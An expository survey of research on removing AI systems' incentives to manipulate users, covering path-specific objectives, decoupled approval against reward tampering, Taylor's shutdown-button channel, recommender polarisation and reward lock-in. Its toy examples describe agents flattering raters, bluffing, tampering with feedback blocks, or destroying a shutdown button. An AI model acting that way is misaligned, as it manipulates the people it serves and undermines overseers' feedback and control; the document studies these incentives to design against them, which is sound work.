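Let $Z$ stand for the delicate variables, $a$ for the action that the agent is considering, and $\bar a$ for a *default action* that the designer has chosen. The *path-specific objective* is the effect of $a$ on utility, relative to $\bar a$, along all paths that avoid $Z$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - \mathcal{U}_{\bar a}.$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent only has to maximise the first. That term is a nested counterfactual, the utility of action $a$ if the delicate variables had the values they would have had under the default action.

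In the rated-answer example, the delicate variable is the rater's mood. If the default is the plain answer, the calculation uses a neutral mood whichever answer the assistant gives. The plain answer then scores 7 and the flattering answer 5, so the assistant gives the plain answer. The natural direct effect of flattery is the difference, $5 - 7 = -2$.

The incentive to influence the mood disappears because $Z_{\bar a}$ does not depend on $a$. The diagram of the assistant's new objective therefore has no arrow from the answer to the mood, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on the mood, by the graphical criterion. The arrow from the mood to the rating remains, so the assistant can still take account of moods it did not cause.

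The assistant's answers still affect people's moods in the real world. But the conclusion about incentives applies to the edited diagram, because that is where the trained policy is optimal.

With several time steps, Farquhar and colleagues divide the world at each step into delicate state $Z$ and *robust* state $S$. They remove all later arrows into $Z$ from both actions and $S$. If the arrows from $S$ remained, an assistant could influence its user indirectly, for example by editing a web page that the user will read tomorrow. When evaluating its present action, the agent assumes that it will later follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

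### The default matters

In the original example, the choice of default makes no difference. If the default is flattery, the calculation uses a charmed rater, but charm adds 4 points to both answers, so the plain answer still wins by 11 to 9.

Now suppose that charm makes people enjoy flattery more and does nothing for plain answers:

| | Neutral rater | Charmed rater |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 7 |
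| Flattering answer | 5 | 9 |

With the plain answer as default, the assistant compares 7 with 5 and answers plainly. With flattery as default, it compares 7 with 9 and flatters, because the objective treats every rater as already charmed. The assistant has no incentive to charm anyone in either case, but in the second case its flattery still charms real raters, so it behaves exactly like an assistant trained on ordinary ratings.

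Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state:

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule for its natural change predicts | The designer knows how it usually changes |
| Fixed state | Its current value | The designer can record it and expects little change |

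They consider the policy baseline the most principled of these and the others heuristics. The three can lead to different actions. For example, suppose the flattery in the last table is replaced with a joke, which gets 9 from cheerful raters and 5 from neutral ones, while a plain answer always gets 7. If a share $p$ of raters is cheerful, the joke scores $5 + 4p$ on average, so it beats the plain answer if more than half are cheerful.

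Suppose all raters arrive neutral, but 60% would cheer up on their own before giving a rating. With the mood fixed at its current value, the joke scores 5 and the assistant answers plainly. With a rule that predicts the natural change, the joke scores 7.4 and the assistant tells it. Suppose also that the trusted policy gives only plain answers, which are so dull that only 30% of raters end up cheerful. With that policy as the baseline, the joke scores 6.2 and the assistant answers plainly.

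Whichever method the designer uses, the incentive returns if the value depends on the agent's actual action, even indirectly. The source of the data also matters. If a developer estimated raters' normal mood from last month's conversations with a flattering assistant, the default would be the mood of flattered raters.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small gridworld in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns little reward. The short route is fast, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can barge them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state in this example.

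| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the game ends | Reward 1, and the game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the game ends |
| Barge | The person falls in; reward 0 | The person stays in; reward 0 |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent in the example uses the fixed-state method, so it plans as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the path, the agent calculates that the short way is worth nothing and that barging gains nothing, so it takes the long way.

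The example also includes an agent that makes mistakes, taking a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. The person's current position is then the river, so at its next step the agent takes the short way. The results below include a third score, which subtracts 11 points for barging and stands for what the designers really want:

| Agent | Ordinary return | Path-specific return | Return with the barging penalty |
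|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific, no mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

In a game this simple, the designers could add the penalty. The objective is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty. Its ordinary return is low by design, because the agent gives up 9 points that it could have gained by using the person as a means.

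Farquhar and colleagues regard the short way as the right choice after an accident, because the harm has already happened. But the agent also has no reason to help the person out of the water. It would not pull them out if doing so lowered its score by 1 point, because its objective leaves out every effect on the person's position, good or bad.

A poor default would also cause a problem in this example. If the default first action were to barge, the agent would assume the person will be in the river by the next step. Barging now and walking up to the person now would then both score 10, while the long way would score 1. The agent would still gain nothing by barging, but it would also have no reason to avoid it.

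### Clicks predicted from original opinions

An earlier design for recommender systems, proposed by Everitt and colleagues in *Agent Incentives*, works in the same way. It rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how often the user would click on the chosen posts. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has reason to choose posts that suit the user, because they raise the predicted clicks.

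In the earlier example, polarising posts get 50 clicks only because they change the user. A model of the original user would predict 30 clicks for polarising posts and 40 for ordinary posts, so the recommender would show ordinary posts.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If developers train it on logs from the running system, many of the clicks on polarising posts will come from people whom earlier posts have polarised. The model may then predict 50 clicks, and the recommender will show polarising posts even though it has no incentive to polarise anyone. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually.

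Farquhar and colleagues classify this design as the fixed-state method, with the user's preferences as the delicate state. It has that method's usual weakness, because a frozen model does not reflect changes in the user's tastes that the system did not cause. A user who takes up gardening will keep getting posts for a non-gardener until somebody updates the model.

### Ignoring a channel

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised a similar idea from the AI researcher Chris Olah. The agent should maximise the utility of an outcome $C$ but ignore its influence through a channel $B$, such as whether somebody presses the agent's shutdown button.

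The default here is the agent's own behaviour. Let $d$ be the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, and $d'$ an alternative. The score of $d'$ is

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[\,U(C)\,], \quad A \sim d,\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

An action drawn from $d$ determines the state of the channel, and a separate action drawn from $d'$ determines everything else. The behaviour $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher than $d$.

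In Taylor's example, the agent has four actions, and its utility function depends on whether anyone has pressed the button:

| Action | Does the button get pressed? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

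No single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed the agent would score higher by making 10 paperclips. If it makes them, somebody presses the button, and with the button pressed it would score higher by shutting down. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. Both actions then score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

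The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real utility is always 0, because it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips only when somebody will press it. Taylor also tried a ten-step game, but readers found that the proposed solution failed because the agent can watch the button and react. One reader's corrected solution has a real expected utility of only 10/9, compared with 9 for destroying the button at the start.

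Using the agent's own behaviour as the default can also give an assistant that already flatters a reason to continue. Suppose again that charm raises the scores of flattering answers only, and that the assistant flatters with probability $r$. A flattering answer then scores $5 + 4r$ and a plain one 7. If the assistant always flatters, a flattering answer scores 9, so it has no reason to change. If it never flatters, a flattering answer would score only 5, so it has no reason to begin. Farquhar and colleagues add a technical reason to avoid such defaults: the standard proofs that training will converge require the filled-in values not to depend on the current policy.

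A reply to Taylor's post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests fixing the default distribution in advance. This removes the circularity, but a commenter objected that the default may then have little to do with what the agent does. If nobody would press the button under the default, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and will not check whether anyone does.

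Another commenter pointed out that the reply's formula can be exploited because it *conditions* on the state of the button. An agent could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Given that the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the formula rates the plan highly. *Intervening* on the button instead fixes this, because setting the button's state directly gives no information about the lottery. Both Taylor's formula and the path-specific objective use interventions.

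They also differ when the agent has evidence about whether the button is pressed. In an example from the comments on Taylor's post, somebody presses the button exactly when a coin lands heads. The agent sees the coin, then earns a reward for making a paperclip if the button is pressed, or a slightly smaller one for making a staple if it is not. Under Taylor's formula, the agent always makes paperclips, because the calculation draws the button's state afresh and ignores the coin.

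A nested counterfactual holds the coin flip at its actual result, so an agent with the path-specific objective would make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, without trying to influence the button. The same property lets an assistant adapt to a user who is about to lose patience for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behavior.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a related training method called *decoupled approval*. The method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor judges the other, called the *query*. Training changes the policy only according to this judgment. If the action the agent carries out tampers with the supervisor's feedback, the tampering affects the score of the independently drawn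 query.

Suppose tampering adds the same amount $c$ to the feedback whatever the query is. Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's honest judgment of the query $k$. The average change that training makes to the policy $\pi$ is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)].$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Its average over the policy's own choices is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The last term is therefore zero, and the policy learns what it would have learned without tampering.

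Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around. The results below are averages of two training runs for most methods:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average real return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
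| Q-learning on approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on the true reward, which the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself, which, as in MONA, gives the agent no credit for later rewards. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by about half or more. The approval came from a program trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not test how well people would give approval.

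In the original rated-answer example, an assistant that flatters with probability $r$ adds an average of $4r$ points to whichever answer the rater judges. The plain answer scores $7 + 4r$ and the flattering one $5 + 4r$, so the assistant learns to answer plainly. If charm raises only the ratings of flattering answers, the scores are again $7$ and $5 + 4r$, and an assistant that always flatters continues to do so. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself, and they acknowledge that their proof does not cover such actions.

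Chatbots pose a further difficulty because a rater has to read a flattering answer to judge it, whereas a supervisor can judge a proposal to push a block without seeing anyone push it. The query itself then affects the rater's mood, which restores the path from the judged answer through that mood to the rating.

### Several designs in one scheme

Farquhar and colleagues argue that these proposals, and some of the designs for updating reward functions, all do the same thing. Each one picks out a delicate state and fills in its value from somewhere other than the agent's actual action:

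| Design | Delicate state | Value filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | The user's preferences | Fixed state |
| Planning with the current reward function | The reward function | Fixed state |
| Feedback under a safe policy | The reward function | Policy baseline, using the safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | Policy baseline, using a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
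| Taylor's proposal | Any chosen channel | The effect of a separate draw from the agent's own behaviour |

Ordinary training also fits the scheme, because it sets the delicate state using the effect of the action the agent actually takes. Decoupled approval instead uses the effect of a separate action sampled from the same policy, and this small change is enough to remove the incentive.

The scheme also includes a method by David Krueger and colleagues that moves each learning system in a group to a different set of users at every step. If a system changes its users, another system gets the benefit. But each system returns to its old users after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive to change users without removing it.

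Planning with the current reward function fits only in its TI-unaware form, because a path through the reward parameters survives in the TI-aware one.

One benefit of the common scheme is that it shows that all of these methods depend on the delicate state being stable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption.

### Penalties for changing people

An *impact penalty* subtracts points for changing a person's preferences. Like a path-specific objective, it compares what happens with what would have happened under a default, but it gives the agent a reason to hold the preferences steady, as in Carey's example of the penalised recommender.

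Suppose a user asks how to cook lentils. A good answer is worth 7 points and happens to get the user interested in cooking. Adding a discouraging remark lowers the answer's value to 6.5 points but leaves the user's interests as they would have been without an answer. With a penalty of 3 points for a change in interests, the good answer scores $7 - 3 = 4$ and the discouraging one 6.5, so the assistant discourages the user. A path-specific objective uses the same interests in both calculations, so the good answer scores 7 and the discouraging one 6.5. The assistant then gives the good answer and lets the user take up cooking.

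Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect a state from one that tries not to affect it. An agent that does not intend to affect a person's preferences can ignore them except when knowing them helps it choose a suitable answer.

The penalty has an advantage over a path-specific objective when the best answer to a question would also make the user miserable. An agent with a large enough penalty would look for another answer. An agent with a path-specific objective would not, because it counts the misery as neither a gain nor a loss.

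### When influence is the job

The objective leaves out all effects through the delicate state, including good ones. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* shows this with two one-step games. In the war game, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. The player earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent sees only whether the player defends or retreats, and attacks if the player retreats.

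In a game where an opponent responds to the player's move, a weak player gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so ordinary training teaches it to bluff by defending. Path-specific training removes the arrow in the causal diagram from the player's move to the opponent's decision, so the objective leaves out the move's effect on that decision. Without that effect, retreating is worth 1 point more than defending to a weak player, and the player trained this way was honest.

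In the other game, one player sees a number and sends a signal, and the other player bets on the number. The first player can earn points only through the second player's bet. Without that path, all signals are worth the same, so the path-specific player learned nothing. An alternative called *shielding* produced a player that reported the number honestly. It starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with better policies that pass a test for deception. However, the test checked every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

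A tutor is in the same position as the signalling player. If the designer treats the pupil's whole state of mind as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for teaching. To give that credit, the designer would have to count effects through the pupil's understanding and leave out those through the pupil's mood. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar choice in a simulated recommender system. They treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, since it seems fair to win loyalty with good service.

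### Language models and longer interactions

Nobody appears to have published a language model trained in 2025 or 2026 on a path-specific objective over a person's state, for either single answers or conversations. One obstacle is obtaining the ratings. The objective requires the rating a person would give a flattering answer if they were in the mood a plain answer would have produced, but reading the flattery may change their mood.

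Of the methods researchers have tried on language models over several steps, MONA is the most similar to path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues point out that using predicted clicks as the objective can be seen as a special case of MONA, with the real reward removed and only the approval left. Under MONA, an assistant still has an incentive to flatter the user to get a better rating for the same message. A path-specific objective that treats the user's mood as the delicate state would remove that incentive.

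*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) also uses causal influence diagrams, but has a language model draw one of its own task, showing its options, its objectives and outside factors. The model refers to the diagram as it acts and revises it as it learns more. This may help the model foresee harm, but it does not change what training has rewarded.

Yang and Yeung's copying method protects a language model from the user's influence by blocking an effect inside the model. A path-specific objective of the kind described here would instead remove the model's incentive to influence the user.

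## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to change its user, but the system's output can still change the user. For example, a recommender's polarising posts might get 50 clicks from everyone, whatever their opinions, while its ordinary posts get 40. Rewarding the recommender for the clicks users would give if they kept their original opinions leaves both scores unchanged. It therefore shows the same posts as before because people like them, and its users become just as extreme as a side effect.

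### Stability

Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, so that side effects seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but easily manipulated state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

They also borrow the distinction in computer security between protecting against accidents and protecting against intruders. Having to type a project's name before deleting it protects against accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. A password protects against both. Removing an incentive is most useful where accidents are already unlikely and the remaining danger is deliberate interference.

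A recommender that optimises only for clicks will change the opinions of users who see polarising posts, so those opinions are not stable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that best suits a user's present world view is also the content that would radicalise them. They use the term *incentivised side effects* for harmful effects that the objective does not reward but that accompany something it does reward.

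A single example can show that a state is unstable, but showing that a state is stable is much harder, because if deliberate action can harm it, a system could also harm it by doing the same thing for unrelated reasons. So stability is a matter of degree and depends on what the system ordinarily does. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for things that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The case for political preferences seems weaker, because people have long experience of campaigners and advertisers but much less of a system that chooses every item for one reader.

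### The impact incentive

Carey defines a concept that covers side effects as well as means. Choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure $\delta$ of the distance between two values of a variable $W$, and a threshold $c$. There is an *impact incentive* on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the unmodelled factors. In other words, anyone who optimises this objective will move $W$ away from its baseline value by more than the threshold, whether or not this helps.

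Whether there is an impact incentive can depend entirely on the baseline the analyst chooses. Suppose again that an automatic checker scores the assistant's flattering answers higher, so that the optimal policy charms readers as a side effect. A plain answer would have left the reader neutral, so with that as the baseline there is an impact incentive on the reader's mood. If the baseline is flattery, the reader's mood is the same under both policies and there is no impact incentive.

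A graph with one decision admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. If $W$ is not downstream, every policy leaves it at the same value. If no utility node is downstream, all policies are equally good, including the baseline, so some optimal policy has no impact. If both are downstream, one can build a model in which $W$ and the utility each copy the decision. The only optimal decision is then 1, which makes $W$ equal 1, while a baseline of 0 would have made it 0.

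This criterion rules out very little. It requires only that the answer affect both the reader's mood and the score, which is true of almost any chatbot that people use. The criterion for an instrumental control incentive also requires a path that runs through the mood to the score.

Influence can also remain when a chatbot has a path-specific objective. Its diagram needs two nodes for the reader's mood, one for the mood that the actual answer produces and one for the mood that the objective fills in from the default answer. Only the filled-in mood has an arrow to the utility, so the graph excludes an instrumental control incentive on the real mood. But the real mood and the utility are both downstream of the answer, so the graph admits an impact incentive on the real mood.

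Measuring an impact is difficult because nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out under the baseline. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of $W$ under the two policies instead, which an experiment can do, for example by randomly assigning each user to one of the policies. This comparison can miss opposite changes that cancel out. If a recommender converted a thousand voters from each of two parties to the other, each party's total would stay the same.

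### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues examined how much influence removing the incentive prevents, using a simulation that David Krueger and colleagues designed. It has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments, in which small neural networks recommend articles. At each step, a network chooses articles for ten users, and each user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type of article. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever the network shows them.

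The networks learn to predict clicks from one step to the next, which gives them no incentive to plan ahead. The incentive to change users comes from a second process, in which copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones every 10 steps. A network whose earlier recommendations have made its users more predictable tends to get more clicks, so this selection favours networks that change their users.

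With preferences as the delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues left the learning alone and changed only the score used for selection, which they recalculated with filled-in preferences. They tried three versions:

- the users' starting preferences (fixed state)
- the preferences that random recommendations would have produced (policy baseline)
- preferences in which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step (state baseline)

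Each version added less than 15% to the training time. Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate. The researchers had not treated loyalty as delicate, and it changed at about the same rate as before, as they intended.

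But preferences still drifted, to some extent even when a recommender chose every article at random. Users in this simulation become more interested in anything they see, and their preferences change faster when they see the same topic repeatedly. An accurate recommender repeats the topics each user likes, so its accuracy causes some of the drift.

The simulation also included Krueger and colleagues' remedy of swapping users between networks at every step. Preferences drifted less at first, but only because swapping slowed the networks' learning. Swapping also kept the networks from fitting too closely to particular users, which eventually made them more accurate. Preferences then drifted more, so stopping the simulation early would have made the remedy look effective.

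These results are weak evidence of how fast real people's tastes change, since the researchers wrote the rule that makes interests grow. But they are good evidence that influence can have two sources in the same system and that removing the incentive eliminates only one. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because nobody had specified what the users' preferences should be.

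### A broader definition of an incentive to influence

Carroll and colleagues think that leftover influence of this kind should count as incentivised. In their model, a person has a *cognitive state* $\theta_t$ at each step, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of these states if the system does nothing. Write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of doing nothing and $H$ for the number of steps. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

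$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

It makes no difference whether the change in the person helps the system to score.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. His two states judge the system's actions very differently:

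| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the objective is what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*, which adds up Bob's judgments as he makes them. The first exposure subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100. Over two steps, constant exposure totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, exposure totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30. With three or more steps, then, the optimal policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks that reflect users' preferences at the time.

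One could simply accept that Bob is better off if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can put the judgments of different selves on one scale and add them up, which philosophers dispute. The numbers would also be unstable if Bob's two selves could choose them strategically. The original Bob could make his objection strong enough to outweigh all the later gains, and Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response.

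This example does not separate the two kinds of incentive, because the system earns its later points through Bob's changed preferences and so also has an instrumental control incentive on them.

### The reluctant poet

The definitions lead to different conclusions in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate every further step of that life at −10.

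Suppose the designers score everything by Derek's *initial* preferences, hoping that the assistant will then have no reason to change them. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the optimal policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, which changes his preferences completely. The score depends on what he wanted at the start and whether he is living as a poet, not on his later misery. The assistant therefore has no instrumental control incentive on his later preferences, but every optimal policy changes them, so there is an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

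Using the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. A path-specific objective with inaction as its default would therefore not help him.

It isn't obvious that the assistant does wrong here. People take up hard vocations knowing they may suffer for them, and some would want a friend to push them. But it seems clearly wrong to keep pushing after Derek has tried the life and wants to stop, and an objective based on his initial preferences doesn't take that later wish into account.

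### Lock-in

Scoring by initial preferences can also keep a person as they are. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences. The optimal policy is then to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he lost interest, the system would keep showing them and draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, after the older worry that advanced AI could lock in the values of a whole society.

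Recording the preferences again later may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more of the same. The problem can also arise in less dramatic cases than conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

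For Bob, lock-in is a side effect, since the objective rewards showing him conspiracy theories, not his belief in them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, lock-in is a means of meeting the objective. A person and a robot cook together in a video game, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At the start they enjoy only delivering plates of soup. Once they put an onion in a pot, their enjoyment of onions rises to half its maximum, and they start choosing to carry onions. Enjoying onions counts for nothing under the initial preferences, so the robot has an incentive to block the person from adding that first onion, even when adding it would raise the team's score.

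The robot's action affects the person's preferences, which affect what the person does next and, through that, the score. Freezing the reward function did not cut this path, so an instrumental control incentive remains. A path-specific objective would cut it, because it substitutes hypothetical preferences for the person's actual ones wherever they have an effect, including on the person's own behaviour.

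### How far ahead the system plans

Several proposals, including MONA, try to reduce influence by shortening the *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps counted when evaluating an action during training. Other researchers have pointed out that influence can increase reward within a single step, or have recommended a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

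A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's mind about a subject, a system whose training covers only five cannot learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to increase total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's case for settings in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive over any sufficiently long horizon. This is because the reward lost in changing the person is limited, while the gain grows with every step.

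The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon takes into account later costs that a shorter one leaves out. Clickbait gets more engagement than news at first, but it leaves users disillusioned, and they engage less afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait for a user who has not yet lost trust. A system that looks further ahead shows news, though under real-time reward it switches to clickbait at the last step, when there is no later engagement to lose. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

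So the best horizon depends on the kind of influence, and one system may be capable of several kinds. Carroll and colleagues construct artificial cases in which the same influence switches between optimal and suboptimal any number of times as the horizon grows.

### Eight objectives compared

If no horizon is safe, perhaps the objective itself could take changing preferences into account. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates, which differ mainly in which preferences they use to score each step. The table gives the optimal behaviour for Bob, starting in his original state, and for Derek:

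| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
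| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system must not alter how they evolve | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
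| ParetoUD | All sets the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. It then picks one of these where no switch to another allowed policy would raise one version's rating without lowering another's.

They conclude that all eight have serious flaws. Most permit bad influence in at least one example. They liken standard training on human feedback to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them, when any flattery has already had its effect. They classify path-specific objectives under natural shifts, and add that this approach forgoes helping people improve more than they would have alone.

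Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD treat both Bob and Derek acceptably, but only by doing nothing. Such caution can also rule out influence that many people would want. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates being nudged, but once she has exercised she is energetic and glad of it, and would want to be nudged even when tired. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to convert Bob, yet an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two alike.

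Carroll and colleagues conclude from this that designers must either be very cautious or make moral judgments about which influence is acceptable. They use tiny examples and assume that designers already know every reward function a person might come to have. If anything, this assumption strengthens their case, because knowing more about what people want would not resolve the disagreement between Bob's two selves.

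### What each definition is for

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues compare their influence incentive with the instrumental control incentive, using an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly. People's preferences don't affect the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. But if random actions change people, any system that successfully optimises this objective will change them. Carroll and colleagues want a definition that covers such cases. They note that earlier work assumed side effects were fairly harmless, and that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation casts doubt on this assumption.

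They call their definition of an influence incentive broader, and it does include side effects, but it does not include every instrumental control incentive. The recommender that is penalised for changing its users' opinions has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. If the penalty is large enough, however, it has no influence incentive, because the opinions evolve as they would under inaction.

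The broader definition also covers a lot of influence that nobody minds. For example, an assistant that serves breakfast changes whether its user wants breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in preferences, but leave the decision to the analyst. The analyst must also decide what counts as inaction, which is hard for a system whose job is to choose what people see. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

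The narrower notion identifies only what an agent uses as a tool for achieving utility, as Everitt and colleagues put it. Its defenders can say that it was never meant to predict everything a system will change.

If a recommender gets clicks by changing opinions, further training will favour better methods of changing them, because they get more clicks. If the change is only a side effect, a more persuasive method gets no extra clicks, and the system has no incentive to overcome a user's resistance. I think this is a good reason to remove the incentive even where some influence will remain. Removing it is less reassuring when the most popular content is also the most harmful, because training will then increase the harm without rewarding it.

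Designers can often use a graph to rule out an instrumental control incentive before they train anything, so that definition helps them choose between training objectives. Finding an influence incentive requires knowing what the optimal policies do and how people react, so that definition is more useful for deciding whether a system is fit to release.

A penalty of more than 10 clicks for changing a user's opinions would make the recommender with polarising posts show ordinary ones instead, which a path-specific objective does not do. But someone would have to decide how many clicks a change of opinion is worth, and path-specific objectives were supposed to spare designers that kind of judgment.

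## What must be known about the true causal structure

The functions and arrows in the rated-answer example are correct by stipulation, but a developer diagramming a real chatbot has to discover them. The developer may mistake a correlation for an influence or leave out part of what happens in a user's head. Even with a correct diagram, the developer may be unable to calculate what a path-specific objective requires.

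### Arrows that only describe correlations

In the original example, a rater is charmed exactly when the answer is flattering. Suppose a developer fits two models to the ratings. In the first, charm adds 4 points, as before. In the second, flattering answers get 9 and plain ones get 7 whatever the rater's mood, because people like reading compliments. Both models predict the same distribution of answers, moods and ratings under every policy. But the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the rater's mood only in the first model.

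Everitt and colleagues give an abstract pair of diagrams with this property in an appendix to *Agent Incentives*. Both diagrams count as causal under an older, weaker standard, which requires only that everything the decision affects be downstream of it. To tell the two models apart, the developer would have to improve raters' moods by some other means, such as buying them lunch, and see whether their ratings rise.

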